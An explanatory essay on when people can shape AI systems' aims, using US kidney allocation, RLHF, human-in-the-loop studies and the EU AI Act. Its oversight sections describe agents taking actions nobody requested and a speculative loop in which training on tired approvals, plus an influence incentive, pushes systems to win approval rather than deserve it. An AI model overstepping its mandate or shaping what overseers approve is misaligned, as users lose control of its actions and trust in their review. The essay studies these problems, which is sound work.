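# Eliciting human goals during AI development and updating them as they change

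## At what points can people shape what an AI system aims at?

An AI system gets its aims from decisions that people make while they build it. They decide what problem the system is for, what data it will learn from and how to measure success, and a training process then adjusts the system to score as well as it can on that measure. AI alignment is research that tries to make the resulting system behave in line with what people intend and value. The most familiar kind of human control comes after the system is built, when a person reviews what it does, corrects it or switches it off. By then other people have made most of the choices about its aims, so it matters when people get a say as well as whether they get one.

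The computer system that ranks patients for donor kidneys in the United States is a good running example because its history is unusually public. It ranks the waiting patients whenever a kidney from a dead donor becomes available. According to the survey materials in *Learning Social Fairness Preferences from Non-Expert Stakeholder Opinions in Kidney Placement* (2024), transplant centres receive offers based on this ranking, each centre accepts or declines, and the kidney goes to the highest-ranked patient whose centre accepts. A national body, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), sets the ranking policy, and a nonprofit called UNOS runs the matching system. The system follows written rules rather than a model trained on data, so the discussion of training below uses an imagined successor that learns.

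### What people bring with them

Intentions, preferences and values are different things, but *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem et al., 2024), a review of more than 400 papers, found that alignment researchers often treat the terms as interchangeable.

A goal is an outcome a person wants, and the standard by which they would judge whether they had achieved it. For someone on dialysis, it might be a transplant that lasts, where lasting means never needing another. A preference ranks one option above another. For example, this patient would take a middling kidney now over a better one in three years. Preferences are evidence about goals, though sometimes unreliable. People prefer things that harm them, as Shen and colleagues note. Their preferences also adapt to their circumstances, so a patient who has been told for years to expect little may stop asking for more.

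Values are more general. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) describes them as factors that guide the decisions people make alone and together. Fairness is one example, and someone has to interpret it before using it to decide who gets a particular kidney.

Problem perception is a person's view of which facts, options and causes are relevant to a problem. Two patients can share the goal of a shorter wait but disagree about why waits are long. One blames the shortage of organs, while the other has noticed that people across the state line wait half as long. They would want quite different things from a ranking tool.

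Many people with a stake in an AI system will never use it. *Appendix A* of the risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes end users from affected people, who don't necessarily interact with the system at all. The term "stakeholder" therefore covers both the surgeons who use the kidney ranking and the patients it affects.

### From the problem to the patient

**Choosing the problem.** Everything is still open at this stage, including whether to build anything. According to *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025), little or no technical work has happened yet, and the people deciding may be executives, product managers or lawyers, but their decisions affect every later stage. Official guidance is inconsistent about who else should take part. NIST lists members of affected communities among those who do design work, which includes writing down a system's objectives and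 assumptions. But NIST's *Audience* (2023), from the same framework, puts those communities in a separate group that informs the builders, a much weaker role than making the decisions.

People can change what a system aims at before it is put into use, as patients, doctors and officials did with the new rules for ranking kidney transplant candidates. Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020) recounts the history as the researcher David Robinson pieced it together. The old rules could send a young donor's kidney to an elderly recipient with few years to live, or an old kidney to a young patient who would later need another. UNOS began a rewrite in 2003 and at first aimed mostly to maximise the years of life that recipients gained. A 2008 proposal with that aim would have moved younger patients up across the board. Its successor reserved the youngest fifth of kidneys for the youngest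 fifth of recipients, and the government objected that this broke the law against age discrimination. One patient with an inherited kidney disease objected that healthy habits had kept their failing kidneys going, and that the patient would now drop down the list for having aged in the meantime. The final rules made waiting time the deciding factor for the youngest kidneys and kept age-matching only for the oldest fifth. They took effect on 4 December 2014, after what Data & Society's *Governing an Algorithm in the Wild* describes as more than a decade of debate and planning.

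**Choosing data and measures.** Builders now need proxies, which are measurable quantities that stand in for what people care about. A proxy can be wrong in ways that are hard to see later. For example, doctors gauge kidney disease by estimating how well the kidneys filter blood. For years the standard formulas set this estimate some 16 to 18% higher for Black patients than for other patients, as ConsultantLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time to Waitlisted Black Kidney Candidates* explains, so their disease looked milder than it was and they were treated late. The formulas rested on studies from the 1990s, and professional bodies recommended a race-free replacement in 2021. Someone involved when the builders chose their measures could have asked where the number came from, but people at later stages receive it without an explanation.

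People can also say how much each measure should count. The OPTN has been planning to replace its current patient categories with a single points score, and in early 2022 it asked the transplant community to help set the weights. Larkin (2022) reports in *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys* that 431 people compared pairs of patient profiles, such as a medically urgent patient and one who had waited ten to fifteen years, on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9. The organisers then turned the comparisons into weights, with medical urgency the highest and living near the donor hospital the lowest.

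Transplant hospital staff made up 65% of the participants, patients 10%, and the general public and others 1%. A committee had spent much of the previous two years choosing the attributes. Participants could leave comments, but in the exercise itself they could only weigh the listed attributes, not add new ones. Freedman, Schaich Borg and Sinnott-Armstrong (2020) worked on the separate system that matches patients with living donors. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, they first asked people which attributes it was acceptable to consider at all.

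**Training.** Suppose the kidney tool learned its ranking by trial and error in a simulation. It would need a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each outcome or action, and training would push the tool towards whatever scored highest. One reward function might give a point for every year of life gained. Another might also take off five points whenever a patient dies waiting, and the two could produce very different lists. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) describes a similar approach for hearts, in which researchers settled on six objectives with clinical experts, elicited how stakeholders trade them off, and then computed an allocation policy to match.

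Often nobody can write the rule down. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, grew up as a way round that difficulty, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains, and it became famous through ChatGPT. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward; RLHF gets the reward from people's judgements. The standard recipe comes from InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model for which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired 40 contractors. It goes like this:

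1. The contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the language model learned to imitate them. This used about 13,000 prompts.
2. The contractors ranked different answers to the same prompt, and a separate model learned to predict which answer they would prefer. That separate model is the reward model: a reward function learned from people's judgements.
3. The language model wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to score higher.

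The ranking and the adjusting can go round again with fresh answers. The usual arithmetic for a reward model, known as Bradley–Terry, is simple. Each answer gets a score *r*, and the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If two options have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring option's chance to about 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made, so the raters' goals affect the scores only through their comparisons.

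Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) worked well enough to change the field. Raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) to those from the older GPT-3 with 175 billion. But Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had aligned the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and not to human values in general. Lambert treats the reward signal as a proxy at best. RLHF is now one part of a longer training sequence that also includes tasks whose answers a computer can check.

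For the kidney tool, doctors or patients would compare pairs of ranked lists and pick the better one in each pair. Their choices could change a lot, such as how much more urgency counts than waiting time, but they could not add facts missing from the data or turn a tool for ranking patients into one for finding more donors.

The complaint that human input comes "too late" is therefore ambiguous, since it can mean after design or after release. RLHF usually happens before release but after the builders have chosen the problem and the measures. A company that hires thousands of raters before launch can answer people who object to correcting systems in public, but not people who wanted a say in what the system was for.

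**Testing.** During testing, people can examine a system's consequences before it affects anyone. For the planned kidney score, the OPTN's committee picks sets of priorities, and a national registry models how each would affect patients. A patient group could ask for its own figures, such as how people in rural counties would fare. Builders can still change weights easily or cancel the release, but to add an attribute they must go back to collect and scale the data for it. NIST would have teams plan their tests as early as the design stage, which is sensible, but the tests then follow the design team's idea of what might go wrong.

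**At release**, people can still decide where the tool runs, when it starts and who may depart from it. Hospital staff can influence these decisions through pilots, and regulators can do so by refusing approval. The kidney score stalled at about this stage. *A Year in Review* (2026), from HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the transplant network (OPTN), describes a review of organs going to patients out of the ranked order. In response, HRSA told the OPTN to pause its work on points-based policies until it had fixed the problem. The pause also applied to the weights that 431 people had helped to set.

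**Use.** A transplant centre can decline an organ offer, and the time of day can affect whether it does. Patients can complain, comment or sue. In 2017 Miriam Holman, a New Yorker who urgently needed a lung, sued over the territories then used to allocate organs, under which a lung from just across the New Jersey border would have gone to a resident there, even one in less need. UNOS later replaced the territories with circles around each donor hospital. Waits had varied by up to twenty times between territories, but according to Robinson in the Stanford HAI account, the debate over the kidney rules had focused on equity and few people had looked at the boundaries. People could object to the boundaries without changing their goals, but they first had to see the problem differently, and the lawsuit led them to do so.

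### Four meanings of "human in the loop"

Companies and regulators often promise a "human in the loop", meaning that a person takes part in a system's operation. The phrase covers jobs with very different amounts of power.

| What the person does | In the kidney tool | What others have fixed by then |
|---|---|---|
| Approves actions | A surgeon accepts or declines an offer | The whole ranking |
| Overrides outputs | A coordinator offers a kidney out of order | The ranking, apart from this one case |
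| Labels data | Doctors choose between pairs of ranked lists | The problem and the attributes |
| Supplies goals | Patients say what a good ranking would achieve | Very little, if the builders ask early |

The line between labelling data and supplying goals is blurry. In *Perspectives on Incorporating Expert Feedback into Model Updates*, Chen, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) distinguish feedback on particular cases from general guidance, and trace how engineers turn each into a change to a trained model. Suppose a kidney specialist says that, other things equal, a longer wait should never lower a patient's rank. An engineer can add training cases that fit the rule. She can also add a penalty for breaking it, so that training minimises L + λR, where L is the original measure of error, R measures the violations and λ is the weight they carry. Or she can allow only models that cannot break the rule.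 If she uses the penalty, the specialist has supplied the standard, but the engineer decides how much it counts when she picks λ. Chen and colleagues also mention experts who advise against using any model in the setting, but they set that case aside because their subject is a model that already exists.

### Before release and after it

Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *AI Alignment*, divide the field's work into forward alignment, which trains a system to meet a set of requirements, and backward alignment, which tests the trained system, governs it and revises the requirements for the next round of training. In their account, backward alignment continues throughout a system's life, even before training. Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, use the same terms but define forward alignment as what happens before deployment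 and backward alignment as what happens during or after it. Their definitions are better suited to a question about timing. They make RLHF a form of forward alignment, although Rodemann and colleagues concede that the distinction is less clear when a system continues training while in use.

They also prefer the later kind when the target comes from observed human behaviour, because biases that enter during training are hard to separate from the model afterwards. This is a serious argument against the usual assumption that earlier is better.

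Their formal definition describes alignment as a process that compares a model with a target, for instance by minimizing the distance ‖f(θ) − g(ω)‖, where θ is the model's parameters, ω is the target, and f and g put the two on a common scale. Forward and backward alignment, in the dated sense, differ in when somebody changes θ. Neither term specifies who chose ω or what happens when ω changes.

Some argue that the people a system serves or affects should help choose its goals earlier, while the problem and the measures are still open. *Co-Producing AI* (2025) argues that stakeholders are often consulted in only one phase, while experts still define the problem. In the participatory projects catalogued by *Voices in the Loop* (2026), however, people most often take part in problem formulation.

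A separate claim is that designers should expect ω to change and should build systems whose aims people can revise. Attempts to model moral judgements about who should get a kidney have tended to assume that people's preferences are stable and well defined. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) questions this assumption. Practitioners have raised the need for revision too, and the American Society of Transplantation (AST, 2021) asked the OPTN how anyone would change the weights in a points score once it existed. Lung allocation has used such a score since 2023, and by mid-2026 HRSA had announced a public comment period on changes to it.

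A person can accept either claim and reject the other. A company could consult patients for ten years and then write their answer into code that never changes, or consult nobody and revise the code every month. The territories are a problem for relying on early involvement alone, because a decade of open debate about kidneys did not make them a prominent issue. If much of what people want becomes clear only once a system is in use, the case for asking early is weaker and the case for building systems that can change is stronger.

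## How well does correction after release work?

A surgeon who turns down a kidney because the match looks wrong is correcting the ranking after release, and a programmer who refuses to let a coding assistant delete a folder is correcting the assistant. To help, they must notice that something is wrong, know enough to judge it, and have the time and authority to act. Researchers studied people in this position long before modern AI, often in cockpits and control rooms, and much of what they found is discouraging.

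### What checking does to the checker

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Anchoring makes it worse, because people agree with a system more often if they see its answer before forming their own. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists both among the reasons having an overseer doesn't guarantee oversight. For example, a surgeon receives a kidney offer with a patient's name already attached, so she starts from the ranking's choice and has to convince herself to reject it.

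Long use can also make people less able to correct a system. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation". As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, the more a system can do, the more its operator's skill and awareness fade, and the less ready the operator is to step in when it matters. A pilot who rarely flies by hand, for example, is out of practice when she has to take over in conditions the autopilot could not handle. Even a skilled operator who has watched passively for an hour may not know what the system has been doing, and has to work that out before she can fix anything.

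The evidence that AI has this effect on its users is still thin. Mitchell and colleagues cite programmers' own accounts of losing focus, and a study in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed weaker brain connectivity. Neither is direct evidence about the ability to catch a bad transplant decision. Mitchell and colleagues also address the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an AI agent, a program that carries out a multi-step task on its own, takes actions that the user is expected to authorise.

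Agents also produce plans, reasons and intermediate results faster than anyone can review them. One remedy is to make the agent stop and ask permission, but the requests pile up too. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, about the company's coding agent, describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people keep clicking "approve" but stop paying close attention.

Approval requests can be hard to understand as well as numerous. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of trouble with agents and users' files, and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the agent's actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Because these are all reported failures, they show some of the ways review fails but not how often it fails.

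### How much do people catch?

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. That number alone shows little, because most requests are harmless and a careful reader would approve them too. So the company also commissioned an experiment, in which a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers and gave them coding work in an artificial environment. The testers knew someone was evaluating them but not what for. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command.

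Only 143 of the testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused early in a session, compared with about 5% after fifty or more requests.

Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most of the requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands, so it had an interest in people scoring low. The testers also had no code of their own to lose. Anthropic's interest doesn't easily explain why the testers refused less often as sessions went on, but they may have grown bored with somebody else's project.

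People did better in a controlled study by Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, an airport trip and tidying up afterwards, which involved 18 actions. The tasks required eleven of these actions. The other seven went beyond what anyone had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. One group of 34 people had to allow or deny every action, and they allowed 96 of the 238 unrequested ones, about 40%.

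Thirty of those 96 approvals were for the same action, calling the airport to confirm the flight. Without those calls, the approval rate drops to about a third. The remaining approvals aren't all mistakes either, because Yan counted an action as overreach if the assigned task didn't require it, and a traveller may be glad to have $12 insurance that she never thought to request.

Yan's participants judged only 18 actions, each with a short, plain-language description of what it would do, and spent about eight seconds on each. At that pace, 200 requests would take 26 minutes, and Anthropic says developers face dozens or hundreds a day. The two studies differ too much in people and tasks to compare directly, but it would not be surprising if people caught more when the requests were few and readable.

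Asking users about something larger than a single command may also help. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, against 3% of individual requests. Plans probably contain more to object to, and they let users compare what the agent is about to attempt with what they wanted. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) recounts earlier interviews with developers that identified four forms of oversight: setting limits in advance, planning together with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result. The first two happen before the agent has done anything. The same paper notes that nobody had yet studied how developers decide on individual requests as they arise, so explanations of why users approve 97% of them remain partly guesswork.

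Human review can greatly reduce a system's errors and still leave its error rate very high. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes MIDAS, which Michigan's unemployment agency used to detect fraud. It flagged people, sent them questionnaires, accused them of fraud if they didn't reply and began to take money from their wages and tax refunds, all without human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44% in cases that a person had reviewed. The reviewed cases may have differed from the others, so human review may not account for the whole difference.

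### A veto does not reach the objective

Even if everyone at the transplant centre is rested, skilled and attentive, they can only refuse what the tool offers them. Suppose the imagined kidney tool gives each patient a score *R*, which counts only the years of life the patient would gain, and offers the kidney to the patient with the highest *R*. If the surgeon refuses, the offer goes to the patient with the next-highest *R*. Even after ten refusals, the next patient still comes from a list ordered by *R*. If the problem is that *R* leaves out how long people have waited, refusing offers won't add waiting time to the score.

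Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, make this kind of limit precise. They treat a decision process as a program that can pause and consult a function *f*, where *f* stands for the person. What matters is how the program uses the answer:

- In "trivial monitoring", the person can stop the program, but nothing else they do affects its result. A route planner shows a driver one route to accept or reject.
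- In an "endpoint action", the program consults the person once, and the answer is the output. The driver picks from several routes.
- In an "involved interaction", the program consults the person repeatedly and each answer can change what it does next. The driver and the planner settle the departure time, the type of road and the number of stops as they go.

Answering twenty yes-or-no questions conveys as much information as choosing one route from a menu of 2²⁰, which is more than a million, but only the questions would be practical for a driver. Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction because it gives people the most influence and reveals more of what the machine is doing along the way. They deliberately leave out human input during development, but that input matters here because even the most involved driver can answer only the questions a designer thought to include.

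Corrections can change a system's objective if somebody collects them and retrains the system. Chai (2026), in *Alignment as Institutional Design*, doubts that this is enough. Chai argues that training on feedback changes a system's outputs but leaves its internal organisation unconstrained, and that some choices about its structure have to come before any learning, just as the number of players in a game has to be set before anyone can play. The paper does not test this argument.

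Mitchell and colleagues have a more specific worry about retraining, which is that poor oversight could feed on itself. The loop runs as follows:

1. Overseers get tired or lose track, and approve plans quickly if they read well.
2. The developer records the approvals as successes and trains the next version on them.
3. Training favours whatever wins approval, such as confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim.
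4. The next overseers see less that would make them stop and think, so they scrutinise less.

Rater fatigue alone can skew a reward model without anyone intending it. If tired raters choose a confident summary over a careful one 73% of the time, a Bradley–Terry model fits their choices by scoring the confident style one point higher, and training then pushes the system towards that style. The model can't separate considered choices from tired ones. A system that learns from approval may also gain an incentive to change what people approve of, known as an influence incentive, which is a larger problem than fatigue.

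Mitchell and colleagues present the loop as a possibility and have not observed a complete cycle. They suggest ways to interrupt it. Organisations could plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, have reviewers write down their own view before seeing the agent's, enforce breaks, and make people regularly do the work without AI. Before training on approvals, developers could check them against independent measures of oversight quality. These measures seem sensible, but they take time, and people may dislike them. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that users prefer systems that do less to protect them from overreliance.

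### What the rules expect of people

Governments have written human oversight into many of their rules for algorithms. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviews 41 policy documents from around the world: 23 proposed or enacted laws, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about two controversial tools for assessing risk in criminal justice and child welfare. Washington State, for instance, lets its agencies use facial recognition in some high-impact decisions if there is "meaningful human review".

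Green finds two flaws in these policies. First, the great majority of the research suggests people can't reliably do what the policies ask of them. The second flaw follows from the first. If everyone assumes the safeguard works when it doesn't, it makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable, and when something goes wrong, a caseworker or a judge gets the blame instead of the agency and the vendor.

Green proposes that the decisive human judgement come before an agency adopts an algorithm. The agency would have to justify in writing why the algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that any planned oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. If an algorithm violates fundamental rights, adding an overseer would not make it acceptable. The proposal rightly puts the burden of proof on the agency, although the reviewers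 would be judging a system that nobody has yet used on real cases.

Crootof, Kaminski and Price are less critical of putting a human in the loop. They ask what the person is there to do, which policymakers rarely specify, and distinguish nine roles. The kidney examples here are illustrations.

| Role | What the person is there to do | In the kidney tool |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, biases and cases that the general rule doesn't fit | A surgeon notices an out-of-date test result |
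| Resilience | Take over or shut down when the system fails | Staff place kidneys by hand during an outage |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for a decision | A doctor explains why another patient came first |
| Dignitary | Treat those affected as people rather than data | A patient puts their case to a person |
| Accountability | Carry legal or moral responsibility | A named official answers for a wrongful exclusion |
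| Stand-in | Show that something has been done, or stand in for human values | A committee member signs off the ranking |
| Friction | Slow the process down | A coordinator must confirm each offer |
| "Warm body" | Preserve a human job | A hospital keeps its coordinator |
| Interface | Connect the system with its users | A nurse helps patients understand their status |

Most of the evidence so far concerns the first role. A doctor who never corrects a ranking may still explain it well, and the patient may value that. So a rule that requires human involvement can achieve something even if it doesn't improve accuracy. It would help if the people who write such rules specified which of the nine roles they want the human to fill.

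A person kept in the loop to be accountable can end up absorbing blame that would otherwise fall on a system and its makers. Crootof and colleagues borrow the phrase "moral crumple zone" for such a person. Boeing at first blamed the pilots for two 737 Max crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. Investigators then found a design flaw in the automated flight-control system. They also found that Boeing had misled the regulator about the system, and as a result the pilots were trained without enough information about it.

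The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes human oversight a legal duty for "high-risk" systems, including many of those used in hiring, education, credit and policing. Article 14 requires designers to build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise the requirements, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret outputs, stay alert to automation bias, and intervene in, reverse, override or disregard what the system produces. Organisations that deploy these systems must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. Much of this answers the critics directly, although the power to disregard an output is still a veto. Mitchell and colleagues object that such frameworks barely address whether overseers can realistically meet these demands at each decision.

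These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) enacted one in July 2026. They will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028. The amendment also keeps the duty for providers to monitor high-risk systems after release, but drops the plan for a binding template. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, the Commission must publish guidance, with a template, by 2 September 2027.

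### The case for correcting late

Nearly everything above is about one person judging one output. People also correct systems after release in slower and more collective ways, by suing, auditing, publishing figures and redesigning, and the problems with individual judgments are only weak evidence against these methods. After a class action, Michigan reversed 44,000 fraud cases, refunded $21 million and committed to involving a person in every finding of fraud. Anthropic saw that its users approved nearly every request, tested whether they were reading them, and changed the default. Whatever the merits of the replacement, the company learned from use that its safeguard was weak. If it had asked users beforehand whether they would read the requests, they would probably have overstated how much they would.

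David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained in 1980 why people so often learn such things late. A new technology is easy to change, but nobody can foresee its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the effects are plain, other things depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. People who want early involvement tend to remember only the second half of this problem, which is usually called Collingridge's dilemma. The first half is just as much a difficulty for them, because people may not foresee what will matter, as the long-overlooked boundaries between organ territories show.

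Collingridge advised preferring choices that stay easy to correct once mistakes show, so the dilemma isn't in itself a reason to wait. For AI, following this advice would mean putting some of the early effort into making later changes easier.

Two firms can't write a contract that covers every circumstance, because they can't foresee them all and some would be too costly to describe or to prove in court. In 1986 the economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued that it therefore matters a great deal who has the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. In 2019 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield argued that a reward function is also an incomplete contract, and that its designers will leave things out for similar reasons. Custom and the courts help to fill gaps in contracts between people, but a machine that maximises the reward as written has no such help unless somebody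 provides it.

Crootof and colleagues give a hospital example of such a gap. A system that estimates the risk of a treatment may assume that blood transfusions are available, which is usually reasonable, but not when the patient is a Jehovah's Witness who refuses them. A designer who had consulted widely might have caught this problem, but others would remain. Although Mitchell and colleagues criticize overseers, they make the same point about agents. They argue that because builders want agents to handle tasks nobody has spelled out, no test before release can cover every sequence of actions or every failure. They want better oversight during use because they don't think anything done earlier can replace it.

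The theory of incomplete contracts also raises a problem for relying on correction after release. Someone must have the right to fill the gaps in a contract, and the parties decide who at the start. With most AI products, the company holds that right. Patients who had no part in that arrangement must rely on someone else to fix problems later.

People may not want to decide things in advance. A second group in Yan's study, of 35 people, wrote their own rules before the simulated day began. For each of four kinds of action (spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information), they could choose "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask", which puts off the decision, for 114 of their 140 rules, and 16 of the 35 chose it for all four.

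The rule-writers then decided badly by Yan's standard, approving 133 of the 199 unrequested actions that came back to them, about two thirds. After statistical adjustment, they blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who ruled on every action. The reason is unclear, because Yan added some of the rule-writers after the random assignment had ended, and rule-writers saw an action only if their own rules had sent it back to them. The result casts doubt on whether advance rules can do the overseer's work, and also on how well people judge actions at the last minute.

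Rodemann and colleagues add a statistical reason for caution about building people's behaviour into a system before release. They list biases known largely from survey research: the sample may come from the wrong population, some people may refuse to answer, the questions may not measure the intended concept, and a hidden cause may distort the pattern. Unlike random sampling error, these biases don't shrink as the data grow. For example, most of the people who weighed the kidney priorities worked at transplant hospitals, and ten thousand more responses through the same channels would have left the sample about as skewed.

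Even a perfect sample would contain behaviour that people don't endorse. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C may pick C over A, then agree that this makes no sense when someone points it out. A system that imitates people's choices copies their mistakes too. The answers people have already seen from a model also affect how they judge the next one.

These are good reasons not to treat observed choices as the target, but they don't justify leaving people out until later. Rodemann and colleagues sort alignment into four kinds, according to whether it comes before or after release and whether it copies behaviour or follows stated principles. They oppose only copying behaviour before release. Their argument supports having patients help write the principles for a kidney ranking in advance.

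Their experimental evidence also concerns copying, not timing. They compared two methods of choosing words from the same trained language model, GPT-2 XL. The first scored higher on an automatic measure of resemblance to human writing (87 to 83), but 66% of human verdicts on coherence favoured the second. So the text that more closely resembles human writing may not be the text people prefer to read. Because both methods act on a model after training, the comparison can't show that late correction works better than early correction.

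Correction after release also has a sampling problem. Approvals, complaints and ratings are observed behaviour, and they come from whoever happened to respond, often in a hurry. Rodemann and colleagues describe a more deliberate process, in which people use interpretability tools to inspect how a trained model reaches its decisions and then change it openly. A company that just retrains on approvals would pick up many of the biases they warn about, along with the effects of the fatigue that worries Mitchell and colleagues.

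### Which failures could people have caught earlier?

Early involvement is most likely to work where somebody outside the design team already knows what is wrong. MIDAS sent its questionnaires to mailboxes that people often didn't monitor, then treated a lack of reply as grounds for action. A few benefit claimants could have quickly pointed out the problem. In 2017, the US Navy destroyer *John S. McCain* collided with another ship, and ten sailors died. The notice showing which station controlled the steering was so small that neither helmsman realised the wrong one was steering. Sailors testing a prototype might well have complained about it. The objective is also best changed at this stage, because an overseer's veto won't change it later.

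Knowing about a problem is not enough to correct it if nobody has to act on that knowledge. Boeing considered and rejected a warning light that would have alerted pilots to a failure of the flight-control system. Consulting pilots would have helped only if Boeing had told them the truth and they had some power over the result.

Other failures arise from how a system interacts with particular people, and these are hard to foresee. There will always be unusual patients. Some wishes form only when an option appears, as with the travel insurance, and sometimes people work out what counts as success only by working with drafts (target emergence). More foresight also wouldn't settle every choice, because two patients may be on a par, meaning that neither is the better candidate but they aren't exactly tied.

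But some problems that appear only in use can still be found before release. The testers' refusals fell from 17% to 5% within single sessions, so a short trial with real users could have exposed that decline before launch. A trial could also have shown Michigan its false accusations when only a few dozen letters had gone out. Trials help less with changes that take years, such as a surgeon's fading ability to judge a match without the ranking. Somebody has to keep checking for those changes long after release, and still be able to change the system when they find one.

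## Do design choices shut out some human values from the start?

Ruth Chang, a philosopher who holds the chair of jurisprudence at Oxford, argues that adding safeguards to AI systems cannot align them with human values, because their basic design misrepresents those values. Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* summarises a February 2025 talk in which Chang dismissed both regulation and methods like RLHF as "ad hoc guardrails" that cannot stop people creating misaligned AI in the first place.

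Chang blames two assumptions that designers make. The first is that a system can achieve something people value by pursuing a measurable stand-in for it. The second is that, for any two options, either one is better or they are equally good. The evidence on the first comes from working systems, while the case against the second is mostly philosophical.

### When cost stands in for need

Chang's example of a bad proxy is a hiring tool that looks for CVs like those of current staff, and so marks down good applicants who don't resemble them. There is much better data on a case from health care. American hospitals and insurers run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex illnesses. Places are expensive, so software predicts who needs them most, and by industry estimates such tools score about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*,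 Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained one widely used tool's inputs, outputs and objective, which outsiders rarely see, and studied its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital.

The hospital automatically put forward patients whose scores were in the top 3%. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. The researchers then simulated a fairer list by replacing healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients from below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the patients put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

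The software did not use race. Its manufacturer had trained it to predict how much each patient would cost the following year, and it did that well for both Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including trouble getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. Because less was spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, using predicted cost as a measure of need understated how much care Black patients needed.

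Doctors had a chance to correct this, because they saw extra information about everyone above the 55th percentile and could recommend patients for the programme. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made the figure 18.3%, a difference small enough to be chance, while choosing those with the worst predicted health from the same score groups would have made it 26.9%.

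Changing what the software predicted made a much bigger difference. The researchers trained three new versions on the same kind of data and looked at the 3% of patients to whom each version gave the highest scores.

| What the software predicts | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
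| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer tried predicting a mixture of health and cost instead, the excess fell to 7,758, a drop of 84%.

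This supports Chang's view that the objective matters more than the safeguards around it. It gives weaker support to her claim that the problem has to be fixed before a system exists, because the tool was already in use across the country and the trial fix changed only what it predicted, keeping the same data sources and training process.

The fix also replaced one proxy with another. A count of chronic conditions gives mild asthma the same weight as advanced heart failure, and it misses undiagnosed illnesses, which are probably more common among people who rarely see a doctor. Chang would expect these flaws, because she argues that measurable proxies can never stand in for values across a wide range of circumstances. She wants small, specialised systems that mostly work with judgements of value directly. But a system can learn that one patient needs more care than another only from something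 a person has recorded, such as a blood test or a doctor's opinion, and the doctor may be biased too. The health-care case shows that some proxies are far better than others, but not whether all of them eventually fail.

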